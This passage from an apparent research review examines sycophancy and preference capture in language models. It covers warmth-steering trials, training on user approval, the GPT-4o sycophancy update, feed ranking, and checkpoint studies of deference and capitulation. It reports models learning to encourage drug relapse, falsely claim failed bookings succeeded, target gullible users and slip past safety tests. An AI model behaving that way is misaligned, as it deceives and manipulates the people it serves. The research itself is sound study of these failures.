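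The table compares people who had a warm model (λ above 0) with those who had a cold one (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
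| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The averages don't show how people's responses changed over time. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones. But separation distress, or sadness at parting, rose by 1.92 points a week across all the models. It rose faster for the warmer models, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

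Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, since one can occur without the other. Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their ratings changed, and found that 23.0% came to like the AI less but felt more distress at parting from it. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person falls into this group. The evidence for that estimate is fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). The month with a warm model had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

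### More warmth is not always more attachment

The trial used five settings so that the researchers could draw a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes with the amount of a treatment. They fitted curves of up to the form

outcome = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³.

For engagement, b₁ was positive while b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the curve rises as λ passes zero and starts to fall before λ reaches 1. Attachment and the desire for future companionship followed a similar pattern. All three peaked at about λ = 0.5, though this position is approximate because the study tested only five settings. The strongest setting put people off, perhaps because they found the model's displays of emotion excessive.

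A company that adjusted warmth to get the best engagement ratings would end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment and the most demand for AI companionship, even if it intended neither. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year. The median model of 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28, not far below the peak of the curve. Developers may have moved in this direction because users' ratings rewarded it, but a trend across models can't establish that.

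This is the closest any trial has come to testing preference capture. The researchers randomly assigned people, kept the model's weights fixed and asked a month later about their desire for future AI companionship. The 5.83-point difference in future companionship-seeking is adjusted for people's initial answers. A month after a single session, the difference was only 1.29 points, which could be due to chance. The direction of the effect also fits preference capture, since any company paid for engagement would profit from users who want more AI companionship.

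Ordinary learning is a less convincing explanation here than in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, where people found the AI better than they had expected. People did not find the warm models more helpful, and they found them less engaging as the weeks passed. But those with warm models came to see the AI as more of a friend (by 14.48 points) and thought it somewhat more likely that AI systems are conscious (4.93). Some may have wanted an AI companion because they now believed that it could care about them.

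The trial also has weaknesses as a test of capture. It recorded what people said they would do, not whether they went on to use companion apps. Its only behavioural measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did, but the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The main comparison is between warm and cold models, not between warm models and the unsteered one, so part of each difference may come from cold models putting people off.

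### Rewards from users' approval

Kirk and colleagues chose the trait themselves. In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn if trained only to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. It talked to users played by other language models, which then gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on those labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad rather than from pairs of replies. They repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

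They did this in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When booking travel, users could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim success, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
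- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The smoking case most resembles capture, because the user starts out undecided and the model sways them toward the choice that earns it approval. But the researchers arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it and then rate the model more highly, and they acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

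In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users still rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else good advice. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the result did not depend on that hint.

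The mixed population also works as a controlled comparison, because one network with one training history met users who rewarded different things, and it gave each group what that group rewarded. The researchers could get the opposite advice about an invented patient by changing only the description of his character. Comparing the model before and after training, by contrast, can't show that approval in particular was responsible, because the experiment had no second model trained for accuracy.

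Standard tests often missed the problem. On two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models frequently scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice in therapy. The checkpoint studies use similar tests, so they could miss a training stage that leaves a model's average sycophancy unchanged but makes the model much more sycophantic toward a few people.

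The researchers also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and learned instead to talk users out of booking. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model. However, the users were simulated and may not resemble real ones.

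### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a product six months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

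In this case, a large developer, OpenAI, rewarded a model for users' approval, and the model became more sycophantic, much as the simulations had suggested. The case is weak evidence about causes because the same update also changed how the model handled memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI has not published a version with only the new reward. It withdrew the update within days and did not measure whether it had changed what users wanted.

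The decision to launch is at least as informative. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy at the time. Approval therefore influenced the product twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release it. This second influence resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their learners.

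*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account from another production team, reaches a similar view of users' clicks. The team was building chatbots designed to be engaging, and trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. It found these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards. People tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users rarely reward a question. After one version failed, the team kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, which weakened the objective but did not remove it.

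### Ranking a feed by what people want to see

The operator of a social media feed can change the feed's objective by changing what the ranking maximises. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a mixed order, without knowing which list each came from.

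Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) than those in the chronological list. They also left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Readers said they would rather see the political tweets in the chronological list than those the engagement ranking chose.

The researchers then built a third list from the same tweets, putting first those that each person had said they wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Changing the objective clearly changed what people would see. But the two lists did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about the two sides, which was the outcome closest to a change in attitude.

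Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes. They note that a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Milli and colleagues also drew their list of preferred tweets from a pool of only about twenty, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen.

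Newer work finds the same gap between what people click on and what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves, and their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* offers a possible reason. Many Democrats on X seem to reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats each reply as interest and shows them more such posts. The study did not test this mechanism experimentally.

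If the explanation is right, a feed can raise engagement without changing what anyone wants. Users who argue with posts may dislike them as much as ever. High engagement alone is therefore not a sign of capture, because a feed can achieve it by exploiting users' existing habits.

### Where the objective ends and training begins

An objective that works through a reward is also a form of training, so critics can fairly ask which of the two the reward experiments test. In the notation used earlier, a prompt trial compares

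Y(a, s, t, o₁) with Y(a, s, t, o₂),

where o₁ and o₂ are two goals and the architecture a, scale s and training t stay the same. A reward experiment compares

Y(a, s, T(o₁), o₁) with Y(a, s, T(o₂), o₂),

where T(o) is the training that results from rewarding goal o. The training changes whenever the goal does, so the difference can't be credited to either alone. The GPT-4o update belongs in the second group, and some people would file it under training for that reason.

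Those who blame the objective can reply that the prompt trials don't have this problem. The instruction to persuade added 34.4 points in the book experiment without changing the model's weights. They can also argue that training is not a rival explanation when it is only the means of giving the model its goal. When Blank and colleagues swapped only the labels on their preference pairs, sycophancy almost disappeared. The result of a comparison like that depends on which replies the training rewards, and the operator decides that.

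The first reply is good, but it applies only to models like these, which follow prompts because earlier training taught them to follow instructions. A base model given the same prompt might simply continue the text, and a model with different safety training might refuse to push sponsored books. The effect of a prompted goal is therefore an interaction between training and objective.

The second reply depends on what counts as the operator's goal. OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to flatter people, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. If the objective is what the company wanted, the update was a failure of training. This report instead counts what the company rewarded as the objective, because its working definition depends on which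 way the objective rewards the change. On that view, the update is an example of the objective's effect, and an operator can choose an objective that leads to capture without intending it to.

Another objection is that the steering trial gave no model a goal. It varied warmth, a trait that can serve very different goals. The steering vector also changed more than warmth. At settings somewhat beyond the trial's range, scores on a sycophancy test ranged from 36.9% at the cold end to 88.6% at the warm end, so people using warm models may have been responding partly to the models' agreement with them.

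The usual explanation is that operators choose traits for commercial gain. If users rate moderately warm models as more engaging, a company that maximises those ratings will end up with moderately warm models, whether it writes the warmth into a prompt or produces it by training on a reward. The dose-response curve makes this plausible, and the reward experiments show that training for approval can produce validating replies without anyone asking for them. But each study tests only part of this process. Williams and colleagues trained models on a reward without real users, and Kirk and colleagues tested real users with a model whose manner was set by hand.

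## Why studies of the same checkpoints disagree

The experiments that gave chatbots new goals all started from finished models, which may already have learned to side with users. Studies of training disagree about when models learn this. Blank and colleagues found the main increase in Olmo 3 at preference optimisation, but Yang and colleagues, who tested the same checkpoints, attribute it to pretraining and SFT. Huang and Cai found that the same model started giving in to users during mid-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues found the largest change at SFT in its predecessor, OLMo 2 (*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, 2026). On questions that the model got right on its own, misleading cues changed 5.3% of the base model's answers and 57.7% of the SFT checkpoint's.

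Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the studies have measured two behaviours with different origins. In what they call deference, a claim in the prompt changes the model's answer. In capitulation, the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. They also criticise the usual score, the share of answers that change, because it depends on how sure the model was as well as on how much the user influenced it.

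### Lead, push and flip

Suppose a model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question, and a user then puts "I think the answer is B" in front of the same question. Yao and colleagues read the probability of each letter at the point where the model is about to answer, with and without the user's sentence. The lead is how far the model favours its own answer over the suggested one:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

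The push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

The model switches to B only if B ends up at least as probable as C, which means that the lead after the suggestion must be zero or less. A flip therefore requires

push ≥ lead before the suggestion.

A push of that size doesn't guarantee a flip to B, because a third option may overtake both.

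For example, a base model might have a lead of 1.0, which makes C about 2.7 times as probable as B. The user's sentence reduces the lead by 1.2, to −0.2, and the model's answer flips to B. Its tuned descendant starts with a lead of 4.0, which makes C about 55 times as probable as B. The same sentence reduces this lead by 3.0, to 1.0, and the answer stays C. A researcher who counted flips would call the tuned model more resistant, although the sentence reduced its lead two and a half times as much.

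Yao and colleagues measured these quantities in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints were four stages of OLMo 2, three stages of Tülu 3, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 started from the Llama base, so the five lineages share four base models. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt named an option in one of 40 wordings, and the speaker was the user, a professor, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept the questions each model answered correctly by itself and suggested a wrong answer. They then sorted each model's questions into fifths by lead to compare models at equal lead.

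Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four datasets. The push from "I think the answer is B" varied much less, by at most a factor of two or three between a model's least and most certain questions. Differences in flip rates therefore came mostly from differences in the lead. When the suggestion was in the prompt, tuned models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

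### A claim in the prompt

To see where deference comes from, Yao and colleagues ranked wordings by how much deference they produced. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether "I insist" produces more deference than "I think the answer might be", and whether a professor produces more than an unreliable stranger. They then checked whether each comparison had the same direction in a base model and its released descendant. Across five lineages and four datasets, the direction matched in 196 of 200 checks. They conclude that deference comes from pretraining.

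This is strong evidence about the order of the wordings, but not about the strength of the effect. Three of the ten comparisons only tested whether endorsing an option has a larger effect than mentioning it. Mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so much of what looks like deference may be the model repeating a letter that just appeared in the prompt. In base models, an endorsement from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention, while one from the professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds.

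Post-training widened these gaps in some lineages. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, attributing an opinion to the professor or the user shifted the output two to four units more than a mention did. In the Llama lineage, including Tülu 3, the gaps stayed about the same as in the base model. A base model may therefore already respond differently to different sources, while post-training determines how strongly a user's opinion affects it.

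### An objection in conversation

To measure capitulation, the researchers let the model answer, replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer. This objection has no push because it names no alternative. The base models abandoned correct answers on at most 20% of questions at every level of lead, except for Qwen2.5 on its less certain questions. The rate was close to zero on the questions they were most certain about. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. At equal lead, every tuned model that the researchers could compare with its base abandoned its answer more often than the base did.

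The stage at which capitulation peaked depended on the training recipe. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint had the highest rate, and preference optimisation reduced it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to preference optimisation and again in the final stage. Blank and colleagues also found a large rise at preference optimisation in Olmo 3. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, preference optimisation raised the rate slightly in Olmo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3. The three studies' results on this point agree more than their conclusions suggest. Preference optimisation can raise or lower capitulation, so a researcher who studied only the Tülu models would reach the opposite conclusion from one who studied only the OLMo models.

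Tuned models switched answers far more often when the user named an alternative. They followed "I think the answer is B" on 12–52% of questions when it was in the prompt, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their own answer. OLMo 2 switched its answer on all of its most certain questions at every stage after SFT began. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than learning from evidence, because a model weighing evidence would keep the answers it was most certain of. Qwen2.5's released version came closest to doing so, switching its answer on nearly all of its least certain questions but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

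Other work supports a distinction between these kinds of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that general pushback engages different attention heads from a user's endorsement of a particular answer. Some of these heads seem to suppress the original correct answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models. The models' ranking by how much they gave in to a user who asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking for a user who merely challenged the answer. Both studies compare pressures that differ in wording, whereas Yao and colleagues mainly compare a prompt with a conversation, and both differences seem to matter.

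The evidence that base models don't capitulate is weaker than the evidence on deference. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the researchers had to exclude it. That left three base models, and no base-model measurement of capitulation for the only lineage with its own base and every later stage. The researchers also measured each lead before the conversation began, and a model's lead may change once it has stated its answer.

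### Does this explain the results for SFT?

Yang and colleagues ran three tests, and the distinction explains some of the results better than others. Their opinion test puts the user's view in the prompt, so it measures something like deference. Base models should already side with the user on this test, and they did more than 70% of the time.

Base models had the highest scores on SycEval, although it looks like a test of capitulation. The design of its rebuttals explains much of this conflict. Each one names an answer, which is wrong if the model was right and correct if the model was wrong. Half of them come before the question, as a note that gives this answer. SycEval therefore mixes deference with giving way to a named alternative, and it contains no bare objections. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the Llama base model switched to a named alternative about half the time in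 conversation, however sure it had been. Yang and colleagues tested the same base model as the starting point of Tülu 3. It went from right to wrong in 59.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 64.6%, which suggests it tended to follow whatever answer the user named.

The prompts also differed between stages. Tuned models received the rebuttal as a chat message, while base models received a plain transcript ending in "Revised Answer:". Base models continue text, and a revised answer is usually a different one, so that label may explain some of the apparent fall in sycophancy from base to SFT. The growing lead is another possible reason, because it takes more pressure to change a model's answer when the model is surer of its arithmetic, but nobody has measured the lead on these questions.

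The language models that judged the answers marked nonsensical replies to a rebuttal as erroneous, and these did not count as flips. A base model could therefore appear to resist pressure by writing nonsense. This would make the base models' scores too low, whereas the "Revised Answer:" label would make them too high. The published rates are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

ELEPHANT, the advice test, fits neither category. A user who describes a quarrel with her sister has not suggested an answer, and the AI has not yet given one that it could abandon. The threshold model does not predict whether the AI will comfort her or tell her that she was wrong. The large rise in validation at SFT is therefore separate evidence that SFT matters.

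The distinction also cannot settle the older disagreement between Perez et al. and nostalgebraist over whether base models side with users, because both tested deference by putting the user's opinion in the prompt.

### Planted answers and two-way choices

Yao and colleagues say that base models largely don't give in during a conversation. Huang and Cai challenge this more directly, because most of their model lineages did so before post-training.

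Two differences in their test might explain this. One is that they wrote the model's first verdict themselves. If the model would not have chosen that verdict, it may favor it only slightly or not at all, so a weak push would be enough to change it. The neutral control removes changes that would have happened without pressure, but it doesn't strengthen the model's preference for the verdict it was given.

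The test also offers only two verdicts, so even a bare objection to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues report an exception to their own result that fits this explanation. Base models did change their answers after a bare objection on the dataset whose questions had two options.

Differences between base models may also matter, because the test format can't explain why K2-Horizon gave in so much earlier in training than Apertus. In Olmo 3, yielding to a bare challenge rose about 2,000 training steps later than yielding to a stated opinion, which is further evidence that the two behaviors can develop separately.

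### How researchers question base models

A base model has not learned to take part in a conversation, so a researcher has to choose how to present one. The studies made very different choices:

| Study | What the base model receives | Answer under pressure | How researchers read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Plain text or a chat template, with "Answer:" at the end | The model's own correct answer | Probabilities of the option letters |
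| Yang and colleagues, SycEval | A plain transcript ending in "Revised Answer:" | The model's own correct answer | A judging model |
| Huang and Cai | Lines labelled "User" and "Assistant" | A verdict written by the researchers | Probabilities of two verdicts |
| Gupta and colleagues | The tuned model's exact prompt | None in most tests, which add a cue to the prompt | The most probable of 16 letters |

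*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses another method: showing the base model example dialogues first. Examples can make a base model much more coherent, but they also teach it how the assistant in the transcript behaves, including how readily it backs down.

The format matters most for Gupta and colleagues' findings. They tested five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers. They left out "Are you sure?" challenges, so they did not measure capitulation. In four of the five families, base models almost never followed the cues. For example, when a user suggested an answer, the Llama base model switched to it in 2 of 412 usable cases, while the tuned Llama switched in 896 of 2,648. A case was usable if the model answered correctly without the cue and then, with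 the cue, either kept its answer or switched to the suggested one.

Yao and colleagues' account does not reconcile this result with their own. They say it does, because Gupta and colleagues counted flips rather than measuring the push. But in Yao and colleagues' data, base models have smaller leads and flip more often than tuned models when a claim is in the prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that base models flip far less. The threshold model makes this disagreement harder to explain.

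More likely, most of these base models were not really answering the questions. Four of them had between an eighth and a third as many usable cases as their tuned versions. On one small set of questions, each of the four held firm in exactly 81 cases and flipped in none. This would happen if each model always gave the same letter, since it would then appear to resist every cue on the questions where that letter was right. The chat template alone probably doesn't explain this, because Yao and colleagues also used one with base models and found only modest changes in lead and push. But they began the reply with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token.

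Qwen2.5 is the exception among the base models, and it supports this reading. It had about two-thirds as many usable cases as its tuned version, so it could do the task. When a user suggested an answer, it changed its own in 25% of its usable cases, against 13% for the tuned model, as the threshold model would predict. Gupta and colleagues offer another possible reason, compatible with the first, that Qwen2.5's developers used tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data.

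They also tried to use the base model's internal activity to distinguish the questions on which the tuned model had flipped from those on which it had held firm. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when it didn't. For the other kinds of cue, the score was nearly the same with or without the cue. The base models' activity thus reflected a user's suggestion even where the suggestion hardly changed their answers. This result is closer to what Yao and colleagues found than the flip counts are.

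One apparent conflict may come only from different uses of the word "base". Yao and colleagues cite Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, as evidence that small base models abandon correct answers about half the time when challenged (40.7% for Gemma 3 and 51.7% for Llama 3.2). But "base" in those results means the model before the researchers steered its internal activity. In the sample replies, the models apologise and praise the user for asking, as tuned chatbots do, so they were probably not base models in the usual sense. The study still shows that models capitulate in free-form answers, not only when they have to reply with a single letter.

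Single-letter answers let researchers measure the lead directly, without a judge. For nearly every checkpoint, the most probable letter matched the one the model went on to write in at least 98.5% of cases. But a model that has to answer at once can't work through the problem again. On questions with a true answer, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

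### A test that could settle it

Researchers could resolve the dispute with checkpoints that are already public. They could test Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Apertus at every available stage, including before and after instruction data was added to the training data. They would use only questions that every checkpoint answers correctly, with at least three options so that objecting to one answer doesn't imply a particular alternative. They would also need to check that each base model can do the task, meaning that it scores above chance and varies its answer letters.

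Researchers would then give each checkpoint the same set of sentences: a bare mention of a wrong option, a user's claim that it is right, an objection that names it, an objection that names no option, and a neutral remark. The mention and the claim would appear both before the question and after the model's answer. The model would defend its own answer in half of the conversations and an answer planted by the researchers in the other half. Researchers would repeat all of these tests on every checkpoint, base or tuned, in plain labelled text, in a chat template and after example dialogues. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) already compares base and tuned models in the same format, but it uses only one format.

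The results should include the lead, the push and the flip rate for each stage, along with free-written replies graded by a judge blind to which checkpoint wrote them. Nonsensical replies need their own category. Advice questions have no option letters, so researchers could write a validating reply and a frank one in advance and measure how much more probability the model assigns to the validating one.

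If base models kept their own answers under a bare objection in all three formats, Yao and colleagues would be right about capitulation, and the early yielding that Huang and Cai found would probably come from planted verdicts or two-way choices. If base models yielded in labelled text but not in a chat template, the format would explain their apparent firmness. If the push in the prompt grew sharply at SFT while the lead stayed the same, Gupta and colleagues would be right that tuning creates most of the susceptibility, even though their base models were a poor test of it.

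## Whether credit can be divided when size and post-training interact

Studies that show when a model learns to give in to users do not show how much of that tendency comes from its size and how much from its post-training. There is a single answer only if the two effects are additive, meaning that post-training changes a small model by the same amount as a large one.

Suppose a developer has four models and records how often each abandons a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. "Tuned" means the chatbot after all its post-training.

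| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 30% |
| Large | 20% | 8% |

The large tuned model flips 12 points less often than the small base model, and there are two correct ways to divide that difference between size and tuning. If the developer enlarges the model first and then tunes it, size contributes nothing and tuning contributes −12. If the developer tunes it first, tuning contributes +10 and size −22.

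Game theory offers a way to choose between them. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change:

size: (0 − 22) / 2 = −11

tuning: (−12 + 10) / 2 = −1.

The two numbers add up to −12, as they should. But tuning raises the small model's flip rate by half and cuts the large model's by more than half, so someone who saw only the −1 would wrongly think that tuning hardly matters.

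### Fifty-six models under the same pressure

A study that tests only one model size can't detect this kind of interaction. Yao and colleagues, for example, tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, Victor De Marez, Luna De Bruyne and Walter Daelemans varied both size and post-training. They tested 56 open models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, from six families: Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2.

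Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions where it favoured the correct answer without pressure and had produced that answer at least once in 20 free-form attempts. They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure to the prompt. Eight supported the wrong answer: a user's belief at four levels of certainty, the opinion of a majority, a random person or an expert, and an offer of money. The other five were controls that supported neither answer, such as a user who mentions being a professor.

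The controls flipped fewer than 1% of answers. An expert's endorsement flipped 55%, a random person's 46% and a majority's 21%. Very unsure users flipped 17%, and very sure users flipped 47%.

To isolate the effect of post-training, De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models with the same family and size. They scored each model by its worst-case flip rate, which is its flip rate under the pressure that worked best on it. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the worst-case flip rate by a median of 42 points when it made the model worse, but lowered it by a median of only 9 points when it helped.

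The evidence that tuning helps large models is stronger than the evidence that it harms small ones. Above 7 billion parameters, tuned models did reliably better than their base models (p = 0.006 on a sign test). Below that size there was no reliable difference (p = 0.77), because some models got much worse and others got slightly better. The effect of tuning differed clearly between the larger and smaller halves (p = 0.0008). But 7 billion is the median size of the pairs, so the study did not find a threshold there. As model size increased, the effect changed direction only once in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but went back and forth in the other four families.

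### Dividing up the variance

De Marez and colleagues then asked how much of the variation between models each factor explains. They fitted the regression

logit(F) = b₀ + b₁ log s + b₂ a + b₃ (a · log s) + f,

where F is a model's worst-case flip rate, s its number of parameters, a its stage of training and f an adjustment for its family. The logit turns a rate into log-odds. The product of a and log s is the interaction, which lets the effect of size differ between base and tuned models. The regression explained about 59% of the variation between models, with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%.

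To divide up that 59%, they used a method named LMG after the statisticians Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Adding a predictor to a regression raises R², the share of variation that the regression explains, but the size of the rise depends on which predictors are already there. LMG therefore averages over orders of entry:

share of predictor i = average of [R²(earlier predictors and i) − R²(earlier predictors)].

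*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) points out that this is also the Shapley value. The calculation is the same as for the four models above, but it uses explained variance instead of flip rates.

Size and its interaction with training together accounted for 63% of the explained variation (42% to 78%), or a little over a third of all the variation between models. Tuning alone accounted for 15% of the explained variation (5% to 34%). De Marez and colleagues conclude that size is the main influence on how vulnerable a model is.

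That conclusion depends on counting the interaction as part of size. The researchers had a statistical reason to combine the two, because when they resampled the models, one share tended to grow as the other shrank, so neither was stable alone. But the interaction belongs to post-training just as much. In the four-model example, a standard analysis of variance attributes 49.8% of the variation to size, 0.4% to tuning and 49.8% to the interaction. Counting the interaction towards size raises size's share to 99.6%, while counting it towards tuning raises tuning's share to 50.2%, slightly more than size alone.

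### A larger lead, more than a weaker push

Post-training could reduce flips by increasing a model's lead or by weakening the push from the user's suggestion. De Marez and colleagues measured both. On identical questions, tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time and base models 23.3%. After tuning, the median lead was 10.75 log-odds larger, but the push was also 2.67 larger. The larger lead therefore explains why tuned models flipped less, as Yao and colleagues also found.

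The push is larger partly because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general. Dividing each model's numbers by the spread of its own leads still left a large gain in lead (1.10 standard deviations), but almost no difference in push.

The seven-point fall in flips would probably hold for other questions of the same type, since the interval across questions runs from 5.2 to 8.9 points. It might not hold for another set of models, and one with more small models could show a smaller benefit or none.

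Size also had different effects before and after tuning. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median lead grew by 2.88 log-odds in base models and by 7.68 in tuned ones. The push grew slightly in base models but shrank in tuned ones. As a result, flip rates fell steadily with size among tuned models and hardly changed among base models, much as in the table of four. Yet the larger base model had the better lead after pressure in 81% of comparisons.

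In tuned models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, the lead grew only modestly, and the push grew relative to the model's usual spread. This may be why tuning sometimes made small models worse.

The researchers also tested whether lead and push could account for the interaction. At each size, they gave the base and tuned models the same average lead and the same average push, simulated the resulting flips, and refitted the regression. The interaction's share fell by about 80% (55% to 92%). They take this as evidence that the interaction needs no separate mechanism.

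Lead and push determine whether a flip happens, which makes the result less surprising. Two models with the same average lead and push should flip at similar rates unless their answers vary in different ways. The calculation traces the interaction to lead and push, but it can't explain why post-training increases the lead so much more in large models.

### Percentages, log-odds and close questions

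Some interactions come from the choice of units. Suppose that making a model larger and tuning it each reduce the log-odds of a flip by 1, regardless of the other. A small base model that flips 50% of the time would flip 27% of the time after either change and 12% after both. The two effects are additive in log-odds, but in percentage points tuning lowers the small model's rate by 23 and the large model's by only 15, because the same change in log-odds changes a percentage less when the percentage is closer to zero.

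*Discourse on measurement* gives an example of this problem from psychological research on memory, in which two treatments have additive effects on memory strength but appear to interact when the researcher measures the probability of recall.

Interactions that disappear when the outcome is measured on a different scale are also common in genetics. A gene variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men than to women, since men are taller on average. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a strong interaction between sex and genetic scores for height in about 300,000 people. It disappeared when they used the logarithm of height. Across 32 traits, they found 188 interactions between genetic scores and sex. Taking logarithms removed 23% of them, and choosing the best power transformation for each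 trait removed 46%.

However, no change of units can remove a reversal. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that an order-preserving transformation of the measurements can remove an interaction only if the lines on the interaction's graph do not cross. In the table of four models, tuning raises the small model's rate from 20% to 30% and lowers the large model's from 20% to 8%. Any scale that keeps the rates in order will show harm for the small model and benefit for the large one. In log-odds, for example, tuning adds 0.54 for the small model and subtracts 1.06 for the large one.

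The division of credit still depends on the scale used to measure improvement. The Shapley calculation gives tuning one-twelfth (8%) of the total improvement in percentage points but 24% in log-odds, so two researchers with identical data could differ threefold on how much tuning matters.

De Marez and colleagues fitted their regression in log-odds, so the interaction they found isn't simply an artifact of using percentages. It is less certain that tuning's effect reverses with model size, because the evidence that it harms small models on average is weak. If tuning helps both small and large models but helps large ones more, the interaction could disappear on another measurement scale. The same could happen with the reward model that made both Llama models more persuasive but helped the smaller one more.

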